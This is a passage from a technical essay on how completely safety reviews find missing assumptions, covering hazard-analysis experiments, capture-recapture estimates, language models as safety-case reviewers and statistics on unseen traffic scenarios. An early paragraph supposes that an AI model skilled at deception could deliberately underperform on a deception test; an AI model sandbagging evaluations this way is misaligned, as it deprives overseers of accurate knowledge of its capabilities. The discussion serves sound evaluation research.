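This $d$ varies with the kind of gap. A team with no camera specialist may be good at finding problems with floors and traffic but have almost no chance of discovering that a hot casting reduces the camera's sensitivity. If the team finds nothing, that is evidence only about floors and traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example in which engineers use an earlier version of a system to check a tool that judges test results. The check provides no evidence about requirements that have changed since that version.

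Repeating a search adds little if each attempt would miss the same things. Google DeepMind ran eleven tests of the model's awareness of its situation, but in nine of them the model had to realise that it needed to change a configuration file. The reviewers concluded that the eleven amounted to about three different tests. A second search is most useful when its result is hard to predict from the first, so the manufacturer should send in a maintenance fitter or a camera specialist rather than another safety engineer from the same office.

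A search may also be unlikely to succeed because something is hidden. A supplier can keep relevant documents secret, and workers may not report near misses if they expect to be blamed. An AI model that is good at deception might deliberately do badly on a test of deception. It would then be likely to score poorly whether or not it had the ability. Without some way to rule out deliberate underperformance, "we tested for stealth and found little" comes close to an argument from ignorance. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge this limitation, but the reviewers object that the researchers give no argument for dismissing it.

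An author who wants credit for an unsuccessful search should therefore record who took part, what they had access to, which methods they used and which kinds of gap they could have recognised. A list of gaps the same team found earlier also helps, because it shows the team can find some. But none of this gives a value for $d$. The external reviewers compared likelihoods similarly and decided not to publish numbers because the estimates were too subjective. A team's sense of its own thoroughness is no better a basis for estimating $d$. To measure $d$, somebody has to give reviewers a case with known gaps and count how many they find.

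## Experiments on how much reviewers miss

Most experiments on completeness compare a team's list with a reference list instead of planting gaps for reviewers to find. The reference list may come from another team, another method or a record of accidents. The lists usually contain hazards, failures or safety requirements rather than assumptions. But the completeness of the hazard list is normally one of a safety case's assumptions, so a team that misses a hazard also leaves a gap in its assumptions.

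Suokas's 1985 Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, used all three kinds of reference list. Suokas had analysts study the same object separately, compared each method with other methods, and compared the results with actual accidents. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) quotes Suokas's scores for HAZOP, the method based on guide words. Analysts identified 89 percent of the known hazards that HAZOP is designed to find, but only 71 percent of those in accident reports.

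Suokas also measured what share of all the findings in an experiment a single analyst or team had made. For hazards, this share reached 100 percent in only one of three studies. It fell as low as 50 percent when Suokas included the events and standing conditions that can lead to an accident. These events and conditions resemble context assumptions more than hazards do, so a team that finds most of the hazards may still miss many assumptions. In one case the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards, which weakens the argument that a list is complete because the team is well qualified.

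### Two teams at one clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) measured agreement between two groups at a London clinic service for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. One group spent two hours on SWIFT, a form of brainstorming in which a facilitator asks "what if" questions. The other spent six hours on a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team asks how each step or component could fail and how serious each failure would be. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked through the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

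The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group listed 72. Two of the researchers then decided which entries matched. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the FMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue, and none of these had a full match on the SWIFT list. Yet all five people in the SWIFT group thought that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

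Both groups' lists also largely left out communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure. Potts and colleagues trace much of these omissions to the diagram, which covered only tasks under the service's own control. A group could consider every step in it and still miss the most serious risks, which arose when patients moved between services.

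The groups differed in method, members and time, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these caused the disagreement. But Potts and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which two hospital teams used FMEA on the same process yet found few of the same risks.

Experts who study a well-documented plant may agree more. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports that it ran pairs of HAZOPs at several sites with equally expert teams. The paired teams' findings overlapped by 80 percent, and each team missed 5 percent of the major accident scenarios that the other found. This is a firm's summary of its own trials, so it deserves less weight than the clinic experiment. It also doesn't show how many major scenarios both teams missed.

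### Comparing methods

Since teams differ so much, researchers who want to compare methods should have each team try all of them. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, did this with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Three groups of seven each used fault trees, FMEA and STPA (the method based on control loops), applying each method to a different system. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. The groups had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it.

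| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of all types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted any software safety requirement in a group's final report as a correct find. They call the first score "recall", which normally means the share of existing items that someone finds. But they divided by the number of requirements that the groups themselves had reported, and the three averages add up to exactly 1, so either no two groups reported the same requirement or the researchers counted shared ones more than once. In both cases the score only shows each method's share of the groups' total output, and it would be the same if every group had found twice as many requirements.

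The differences were statistically significant, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners write longer and more varied lists with STPA, but it doesn't show how complete those lists were. Only five of the students had any background in safety analysis, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that students may not represent professionals. They also describe an earlier case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which Leveson and colleagues used STPA to find hazards that the aviation industry's usual procedure had omitted, particularly those involving software and people. Both results favour STPA, though the second comes from the method's inventor.

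### Checking lists against accidents

Accident records give a list of hazards to check an analysis against that doesn't depend on what other analysts thought of. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and took another 18 from a databank. For each contributing cause, they judged whether each of four methods, including HAZOP, would have identified it.

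Suokas and Pyy concluded that the methods would have identified 55 percent of the causes. The figure was 66 percent for physical causes, 49 percent for human ones and 33 percent for those involving management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misjudgements of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. This suggests that the robot's manufacturer is more likely to think of a dirty lens than of a shift leader who switches the detection off. The true figures could be lower, because Suokas and Pyy were judging what the methods would have revealed, and people who already know why an accident happened may overestimate how easily a team would have foreseen it.

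*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) avoided this problem by checking lists that real teams had written. The teams were the two hospital groups that had agreed on so little, who had analysed the use of two antibiotics. The researchers found 22 incidents within the scope of the analysis in three years of incident reports. They counted an incident as foreseen if the teams had identified its type, and 13 of the 22 were. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

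The reports covered the three years up to January 2009 and the teams began work that year, so they would have found the omitted doses by searching the hospitals' own database. Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 healthcare professionals to comment on the lists. Three replied, and one of them, an outsider, pointed out that the teams had overlooked checking for allergies.

Incident records are also incomplete, because people don't report every incident and a rare but deadly one may not have happened yet. A list that misses a common accident is certainly incomplete, but covering every past accident doesn't rule out serious gaps.

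The United States made hazard reviews compulsory for plants with highly hazardous chemicals in 1992, and companies have since carried out many thousands. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, cites work by J. R. Taylor on the pitfalls of HAZOP, but observes that little had been written about how well such reviews identify accidents. Baybutt suggests why reviews miss accidents but does not measure how many they miss. Teams divide a plant into sections, so they may miss an accident whose causes lie in different sections. They tend to dismiss scenarios that none of them has experienced. After discovering a serious danger, they may feel that they have finished with that section and move on too soon, in which case the discovery is poor evidence that they searched the section thoroughly.

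### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and counting how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. Safety engineers can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to two separate reviews. Suppose two analysts examine the robot's safety case, and the first finds 24 assumptions, the second finds 20, and 16 are on both lists.

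The second analyst has found 16 of the first analyst's 24 assumptions, or two-thirds. If the second analyst is equally good at finding the assumptions that the first one missed, the 20 on the second list are two-thirds of the total. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the lengths of the lists and $m$ for the number shared, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{24 \times 20}{16} = 30.$$

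Together the analysts have found $24 + 20 - 16 = 28$ assumptions, so about two seem to remain.

The estimate is too low if some assumptions are easier to find than others. The following table gives the same totals, but half of the assumptions are easy to find and half are hard.

| Assumptions | First analyst | Second analyst | Shared | Found by either | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
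| Hard | 4 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| All | 24 | 20 | 16 | 28 | 40 |

The formula works for each group separately, since $20 \times 15/15 = 20$ and $4 \times 5/1 = 20$. For the combined lists it still gives 30, although there are 40 assumptions and 12 remain to be found. The analysts share so many finds partly because both found the easy ones, but under the formula, that much overlap implies they have found nearly everything.

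More generally, let $p$ and $q$ be the first and second analysts' chances of finding a given assumption, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the averages over all $N$ assumptions. For long lists, the estimate is roughly

$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar p\,\bar q}{\bar p\,\bar q + \operatorname{Cov}(p,q)}.$$

The covariance $\operatorname{Cov}(p,q)$ is positive when the same assumptions are easy for both analysts to notice, which makes the estimate too low. In the example, $\bar p\,\bar q = 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ and the covariance is 0.1, so the estimate is $40 \times 0.3/0.4 = 30$. Shared training increases the covariance because it teaches people to notice the same things. Blind spots are worse, because adding another hundred assumptions that neither analyst could recognise would leave both lists unchanged and the estimate at 30.

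The estimate can also be too high. A camera specialist and a flooring specialist may find few of the same assumptions because they know different subjects. Whoever compares the lists may also fail to recognise that two entries describe the same assumption. If that person spots only 12 of the 16 shared assumptions, the estimate rises from 30 to 40.

Caseley and colleagues tried the method on a real project in which two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a military land vehicle. Each kept a hazard log. An independent safety auditor compared the logs halfway through the assessment phase, and a different auditor, who had not seen the first results, compared them at the end. The midpoint figures exclude some optional features that the customer later abandoned.

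| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Shared | Found by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, the contractors appeared to have missed only one hazard between them. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the contractors' work had matured. But the logs contained 56 different hazards at the midpoint, more than the total estimated later. The contractors may have merged some entries or changed their designs, or the second auditor may have been more willing to treat entries as the same hazard. Caseley and colleagues warn that matching entries is subjective.

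The contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard, used similar techniques and put in similar effort. Caseley and colleagues take this as a reason to trust the comparison, but it is also a reason to expect the contractors to have missed the same things.

A count of hazards, or an estimate of how many are missing, also doesn't measure how serious they are. The contractors gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards they shared. For two of the others, one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic, the two ends of the scale. Differences in design explained many of the disagreements, since one contractor's equipment contained more toxic material.

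Potts and colleagues used a version of the same formula to estimate that the clinic service had 190 risks, of which the two groups had found about 110. They counted each partial match as half a match. Counting partial matches as full ones would lower the estimate to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to nearly 260. All three estimates may be too low, because the groups worked from the same diagram and were unlikely to think of risks outside it.

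Each group found only about a third of the risks that the other found. If a team with a one-in-three chance of finding a gap finds none, its report has a weight of just 0.2, on a scale from zero to one, by the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss.

### Language models as reviewers

Engineers have tried since the late 1980s to automate hazard reviews. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, survey these attempts and report that only about 10 to 30 percent of the scenarios produced by one program, HAZID, were correct and useful. Developers of other programs claimed much better results, but nobody had compared the programs on the same plants. HAZID's percentage reflects false alarms and doesn't measure recall, which depends on how many real scenarios the program missed. A good test has to measure both, because a program that listed every imaginable scenario would have perfect recall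 and be useless.

Large language models need much less preparation than these programs. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could find the defeaters that people had already raised against two safety cases. The first, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters, was for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from its own beams. The second, with six claims and 20 defeaters, argued that a drone's battery had enough charge for its mission. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, without examples or documents about the system, and asked for all the claim's defeaters.

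Two of the researchers separately compared the answers with the human-made lists and recorded a complete match, a partial match or none. If one judged a match complete and the other partial, they counted it as partial. The model fully identified more than half of the defeaters in each case and partially identified more than a third. It missed 17 altogether, fewer than 15 percent. These are good results for a model with so little information, although the score depends on how much credit one gives for partial matches.

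The 17 omissions are especially relevant to lists of assumptions because Gohar and Lutz found that the model struggled with defeaters that challenged an assumption implicit in the claim. For example, one claim about the accelerator depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal might falsely indicate that the beam could continue. The model didn't raise this doubt.

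For the drone, the researchers kept asking the model for more defeaters and obtained five reasonable ones that were missing from their own list. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging interference, such as attacks by birds, which do happen. A scorer who accepted only listed defeaters would have marked this one wrong, which is a weakness of using a human-made list as the reference. The model also produced redundant and far-fetched defeaters, such as ones about budgets. Gohar and Lutz don't report how often it did so, so the study doesn't show how much time an engineer would lose sorting through them.

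*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested four newer models as reviewers: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed four published assurance cases under four criteria, with three styles of prompt and five runs of each, making 960 reviews. The researchers had no reference list of faults, so they couldn't measure recall. Instead, one of them rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

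Detailed instructions made the reviews much more informative. With a simple prompt, the average informativeness scores were between 2.65 and 3.65, where lower is better. With a prompt that set out the steps of the review, they were between 1.1 and 2.05. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall, followed by GPT-4.1. In one review, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that a safety case for a pain-relief pump gave no evidence for its claim that the pump prevents overdoses. This comment is useful, but the gap was visible in the diagram, unlike a missing assumption.

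Yu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the cases. The average ratings were all moderate, but the models agreed on individual ratings about as often as chance would predict. Their scores on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A team therefore can't rely on one model's approval of a safety case, because another model might rate it differently. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed, partly because the models sometimes invented facts or made comments too general to help.

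Current models are much more capable than the five in these studies, so the results don't show what the best models would miss today. They also don't show how much a second model adds to the first. Models trained on similar text may share blind spots, and if they do, capture-recapture with two models would give too low an estimate. A 2025 review of the field, co-written by Graydon and cited by Yu and colleagues, concluded that it was too early to say whether language models can do this kind of work.

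### Testing the confidence argument itself

No experiment seems to have tested whether writing a confidence argument makes a list of assumptions more complete. Supporters of the method have offered worked examples, such as the insulin pump, and single reviews without a comparison group, such as the review of the infusion pump case. In 2026, Gohar and colleagues described the analysis of defeaters as largely ad hoc.

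Researchers could test the method by taking a thorough safety case, deleting ten of its assumptions and giving it to twenty teams. Half of the teams would write a confidence argument for the shortened list, and the others would spend the same amount of time searching for missing assumptions however they liked. Without equal time, a better result might only show that longer reviews find more. The researchers would count how many deleted assumptions each team restored, giving more credit for those that prevent more harm, and would also record false alarms.

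Even then, researchers can delete only assumptions that somebody has already thought of, and reviewers may find these more easily than assumptions nobody has thought of.

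## Statistical evidence on what has not yet been seen

Records of a system at work contain situations that nobody thought of in advance, and counting them gives some idea of how many more there may be. The robot's manufacturer could mount an ordinary video camera in the hall, record every crossing and sort the crossings into kinds, such as one upright worker, two workers carrying a crate, or somebody kneeling. A new kind often reveals a missing assumption. Statistics can put an upper bound on how common the unseen kinds are, but they can't describe them. All the factory numbers are again invented.

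### How long a rare kind can escape

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all crossings are of some particular kind. A single crossing is of a different kind with probability $1-p$. If the crossings are independent, the probability that the kind escapes $n$ of them is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

To have a 99 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the manufacturer needs $(1-p)^n \le 0.01$, which means

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{4.6}{p}.$$

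Suppose a kind of crossing makes up a fraction $p$ of all crossings. A random sample needs about $3/p$ crossings to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of that kind. If the kind makes up one crossing in 10,000, that is about 30,000 crossings, and a 99 percent chance takes about 46,000. The manufacturer staged only 2,000 crossings in March. Even if they had been a random sample, there would have been an 82 percent chance that none was of that kind.

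A kind of situation that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many samples to observe. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) estimates that traditional testing could take decades, or hundreds of millions of miles, to cover the full range of situations an automated vehicle may meet.

### Collecting coupons

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses the coupon collector's problem to decide when developers can stop collecting driving data. In a familiar version of the problem, a child keeps buying packets of football pictures until they own every player. Here, each type of traffic scenario, such as another car cutting in, corresponds to a player, and each recorded scenario corresponds to a picture from a packet.

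Unlike the collector, who knows how many players there are, developers don't know how many scenario types there are. Hauer and colleagues therefore add one hypothetical new type with a chosen probability $p_{\text{new}}$ and scale down the probabilities of the known types so that the total is still 1. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared at least once, records the number of draws, and repeats this many times. The required number of samples is the number of draws that was enough in, say, 99 percent of the runs.

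They tried this on four sets of scenario types, three of them fictional and one based on American traffic data. These are the results for two of the fictional sets, next to the figures from the simple formula:

| Probability of the new type | Formula, 99% | Highway, 45 types | City, 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 4,594 | 62,250 |
| 0.0001 | 46,050 | 46,561 | 63,862 |
| 0.00001 | 460,515 | 512,982 | 458,658 |

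Both sets represent 50,000 collected scenarios. For the highway, this is enough to draw a conclusion about a new type with a probability of 0.0001, but not about one with a probability of 0.00001, so the developers would have to collect more.

The simulation mostly matches the formula, because the rarest type is nearly always the last to appear. The city set differs in the top two rows because some of its known types are as rare as 0.0001, and the simulated collector has to find those again too. Developers who want to know whether an unknown type exists don't need to rediscover the known ones, so the formula fits their question more closely. The highway figure in the bottom row is about 11 percent above the formula's. The known highway types are far too common to cause the difference, and Hauer and colleagues don't explain it.

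### What the 99 percent refers to

If a new highway type with a probability of 0.0001 or higher existed, the developers would have had a 99 percent chance of seeing it. Hauer and colleagues wrongly treat this figure as the probability that no such type exists. That probability also depends on how likely such a type was to exist before the developers looked.

Let $\pi$ be that earlier probability, for a type that makes up exactly one scenario in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it exists although 46,050 samples have not contained it is

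$$\frac{0.01\,\pi}{0.01\,\pi + (1-\pi)}.$$

| Probability before looking | Probability after not finding it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |

Developers who have seen new types appear for years should probably start near the bottom of this table. There, the data reduce near-certainty that the list is incomplete to an even chance, which is a large change but still far short of 99 percent confidence that the list is complete.

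The calculation also covers only one kind, while a list may lack hundreds. To cover them all, the manufacturer can fix its list of kinds first and then record new crossings. If the unlisted kinds, however many there are, have a combined probability of $U$, then $n$ new crossings contain none of them with probability $(1-U)^n$. Recording 50,000 new crossings without an unlisted kind is therefore evidence against any $U$ above 0.00006, which would give that result less than a 5 percent chance.

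The result is strong, but the factory's limit is one missed worker in 10 million crossings. Bringing $U$ below that limit would take 30 million crossings without a new kind, or 82 years at 1,000 crossings a day.

### Kinds seen only once

In practice, new kinds keep turning up, and the manufacturer adds them to the list. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, works in this case. It estimates the unseen mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ samples, then

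$$\text{unseen mass} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose the factory's camera records 10,000 crossings, and 12 kinds of crossing appear only once each, such as a worker on crutches or somebody pushing a broken robot. The estimated chance that the next crossing will be of a kind not yet recorded is $12/10{,}000$, or about one in 830.

This works because any one of the 10,000 crossings could have come last. It would then have been the first of its kind only if its kind appears nowhere else in the records, which is true of 12 crossings. A kind with probability $p$ appears exactly once with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, so the expected value of $f_1/n$ is the sum of $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ over all kinds. This is almost the same as the expected unseen mass, which is the sum of $p(1-p)^n$.

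The method doesn't require guessing how many kinds exist or how rare they are, which makes it more useful than choosing a $p_{\text{new}}$. But it gives only an estimate. If no kind has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though a new kind could still appear.

### How many kinds remain

Biologists estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019) points out that missing classes of traffic scenario are the same sort of "unseen species problem". *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (Celin, 2019), a thesis written with the Dutch research organisation TNO, tries the biologists' estimators on real traffic.

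Twenty drivers drove a fixed 46-kilometre route near Amersfoort in dry weather and daylight. Celin divided the road around the car into twelve cells and classified each sample by which cells other vehicles occupied. With at most six vehicles, there are 2,510 possible classes. The 23,412 samples contained 616 of these classes, and 163 appeared only once.

The unseen mass is therefore about $163/23{,}412$, or 0.7 percent. The drivers had seen the classes that make up over 99 percent of their traffic, but only a quarter of the classes that could occur. The author of a safety case could call either figure "completeness", so an auditor should ask which one is meant.

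Estimating the number of classes is much harder than estimating the unseen mass. One of the estimators, by the statisticians Chao and Lee, is

$$\hat N = \frac{F}{\hat C} + \frac{f_1}{\hat C}\,\gamma^2,$$

where $F$ is the number of classes seen, $\hat C = 1 - f_1/n$ is the estimated probability of all the seen classes together, and $\gamma$ measures how unequal the classes are in frequency. If all classes were equally common, $\gamma$ would be zero and the estimate for Celin's data would be 620, only four more than the drivers saw. Two ways of estimating $\gamma$ from the data gave 1,812 and 4,494 classes instead, and a third estimator, which concentrates on the rarer classes, gave 1,182. Almost everything depends on the correction for unequal frequencies, and the data don't determine it well.

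The estimators did much better with at most three vehicles. The drivers had seen 294 of the 299 possible arrangements, and the three estimates lay between 295 and 307. So the estimates scatter unless the search is nearly finished, which at least makes disagreement between them a useful warning. Like capture-recapture with two reviewers, the estimators can't count what has no chance of appearing, so no estimate from these drives includes rain or darkness.

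Engineers also draw saturation curves, which plot the number of different kinds found against the number of samples. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, and its slope is the rate at which new kinds appear. Celin plotted the number of classes seen only once in the same way. With at most three vehicles, this number had fallen almost to zero by the end, but with six it was still rising.

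It is easy to read too much into a flat curve. If a new kind appears once in 1,000 crossings, the curve looks level on most charts, but that rate is 10,000 times the rate of missed workers that the factory tolerates. Koopman (2020), a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, warns in *Coverage Driven Metrics* that when surprises become very infrequent, developers still have not found them all. Looking for more in this way has only become too expensive, and developers need another plan for the rest.

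### Completeness and coverage of recordings

Even when developers know every kind of situation, they may not know how much each kind varies. De Gelder and colleagues measured this for braking. They took about 2,800 braking manoeuvres from 60 hours of driving and described each by its average deceleration, the drop in speed and the final speed. From these they estimated a probability density $\hat f_n$, which shows how common each combination of values is. They measure completeness by the expected squared difference from the true density $f$:

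$$E\int \bigl(f(x) - \hat f_n(x)\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

A smaller error means more complete data. Because $f$ is unknown, the error is approximated from the data. In a test on artificial data with a known density, the approximation followed the real error closely.

The amount of data they needed depended heavily on one assumption. If the deceleration was independent of the two speeds, about 800 manoeuvres were enough to reach an error of 0.003. Without that assumption, they would have needed about 28,000, ten times as many as they had. They suggest an error of around 0.001 for studying edge cases, and extending their fitted curves to that error gives roughly 50,000 manoeuvres with the assumption and 10 million without it. These are very rough guesses, because the curves were fitted to fewer than 3,000 manoeuvres. But the estimates show that a claim of complete data can depend on an assumption that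 belongs on the safety case's list.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, take up a different problem, which is whether the scenarios that developers extract from recordings leave parts of the recordings out. One of their four measures is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\min\bigl(1, M(t)\bigr),$$

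where $T$ is the set of recorded moments and $M(t)$ is the number of scenarios in progress at time $t$. The other measures count how many relevant vehicles take part in a scenario, for how much of the time they do so, and how many listed features of the operational design domain appear in each category.

They used drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways and ten categories of scenario, such as following a braking car. The scenarios covered about 75 percent of the moments. In the rest, no other vehicle was doing anything the categories describe. Adding one more category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100 percent. (The ego vehicle is the one whose surroundings the developers are studying.)

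De Gelder and colleagues note that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" would achieve full coverage but could hide important details. The drone study by Glasmacher and colleagues has the same weakness, since every second of traffic matched some basic scenario. Low coverage is therefore more informative than high coverage, because it gives developers specific moments to examine. For example, a count of the vehicles near the ego vehicle showed that the ten categories mostly left out cars behind it.

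### How the categories change the answer

All these methods count kinds, so someone must decide what counts as a kind. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tested how much this decision matters. They trained a neural network to sort three-second motorway scenarios by similarity into 64, 128 or 256 categories, though it used only 253 of the 256. They applied the coupon method to each result. The table gives the number of samples needed for a 95 percent chance of having seen every category, including the hypothetical new one.

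| Categories | New one at 0.001 | New one at 0.0001 | New one at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |
| Formula for the new one alone | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

In the first column, doubling the number of categories from 64 to 128 multiplies the data needed by almost eight. The training set had 9,841 scenarios, so it is complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128. In the last column, the number of categories makes almost no difference.

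Roßberg and colleagues' result is consistent with Hauer and colleagues' earlier finding that the number of known types hardly matters, although Roßberg and colleagues see a contradiction. Finer categories are rarer, and the rarest one determines how long the collector has to wait. A category with one member among 9,841 scenarios would by itself require about 29,500 samples, which is close to the figure for 128 categories. Once the hypothetical category is rarer than all the real ones, it alone determines the total. The same effect appears in Hauer and colleagues' fictional city, which has only 30 types.

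The figures are approximate, because Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations and their precision target would have required trillions. They also selected the scenarios so that keeping the lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, which means the category frequencies are not those of real traffic.

A more basic problem with using such a network to argue for completeness is that it assigns each scenario to the closest category, however distant, so no scenario can ever count as new. A kangaroo on the motorway would go into whichever category its movements most resembled. Hauer and colleagues mention a similar problem in the American data, where researchers had defined six types by hand and mapped every recording to one of them.

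Categories based on movement also hide perception problems. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks. A catalogue of vehicle and pedestrian movements would list those people as ordinary pedestrians.

The same would happen to the worker in front of the oven wall if the manufacturer sorted crossings by posture and direction. Records from the robot's own infrared camera would be worse, because they would show an empty aisle instead of a crossing. The manufacturer therefore needs a second camera of a different type, and someone to check whether each miss had a cause that the categories leave out.

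### Dependent samples and a changing world

The formulas require independent samples, but operating data are rarely independent. Suppose that on one day in 100 the hall is so hot that overalls and walls have the same temperature, and that the manufacturer records 1,000 crossings on each of 50 days. Over the years, 1 percent of crossings happen in such heat. If these were spread at random, a sample of 50,000 crossings would almost certainly include some. But they all fall on the same days, so the manufacturer effectively has only 50 samples, and the chance of missing the heat is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60 percent.

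Koopman lists similar clusters for fleets of cars, such as blizzards, the change to summer time and pedestrians' Halloween costumes. Because such events affect many vehicles at once, they can also do a lot of damage before engineers have time to correct the fault.

Samples must also come from the places where the system will operate. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country won't reveal the scenarios that are common in mountains. Koopman retells a story about a test vehicle that met its first kangaroos in Australia. Its software estimated an animal's distance by assuming that its feet were on the ground, which is often false of a kangaroo. No amount of driving in countries without kangaroos would have exposed that assumption.

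The data also go out of date. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Koopman (2025) points out that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. If the camera supplier updates the software every month, the manufacturer may never collect 46,000 crossings with the same version. It can still use the older records to show which kinds of crossing occur, since the update doesn't change the workers. But it can't assume that the new version handles them as the old one did. Monitoring after release can detect some of these changes.

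A reply in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion accepts that the assumptions are normally false but defends the calculations as a check on optimism. Data that would be too few even if nothing changed are certainly too few in practice. In commercial aviation, for example, the operating hours before certification add almost no support to a claim of at most one accident in a billion hours. The formulas are therefore safer to use for refuting a claim of completeness than for supporting one.

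### The heavy tail

Even if samples are independent and the world does not change, there may be too many rare kinds of event to find them all. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if very rare events are together too common to ignore. For example, if 10,000 kinds of crossing each have a probability of one in a million, together they make up 1 percent of all crossings.

After 50,000 crossings, the manufacturer will have seen about 490 of these kinds. Even if it makes the robot safe for all of them, 0.95 percent of crossings will be of kinds it has not seen. Yet by the coupon method it has enough data to look for any kind with a probability of 0.0001, so it could still report a complete list at that level. Reducing the share of crossings that are of unseen kinds to one in 10,000 would take about 4.6 million crossings.

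In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two hypothetical cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise and the second faces 100,000.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles of testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
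| Result of fixing every kind seen | With luck, no surprises remain | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

Before testing, surprises are equally frequent in both cars, but the Good–Turing estimate would distinguish them. By the end of the test, hardly any kind of surprise will have occurred exactly once in the first car, compared with about 990 kinds in the second. Over a billion miles, 990 works out to one surprise every 1.01 million miles, which is the second car's remaining rate after the repairs. Developers can make it much harder to mistake the second car for the first by publishing the number of kinds seen once along with the total.

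In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. The calculation assumes that each repair removes one kind of surprise, but some repairs remove more. Koopman expects developers to benefit somewhat from generalising from what they observe to whole classes of unusual situations. Making the factory robot stop for any solid object, for example, would deal with many kinds of surprise at once. A repair can also fail to remove any. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train the robotaxi company Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

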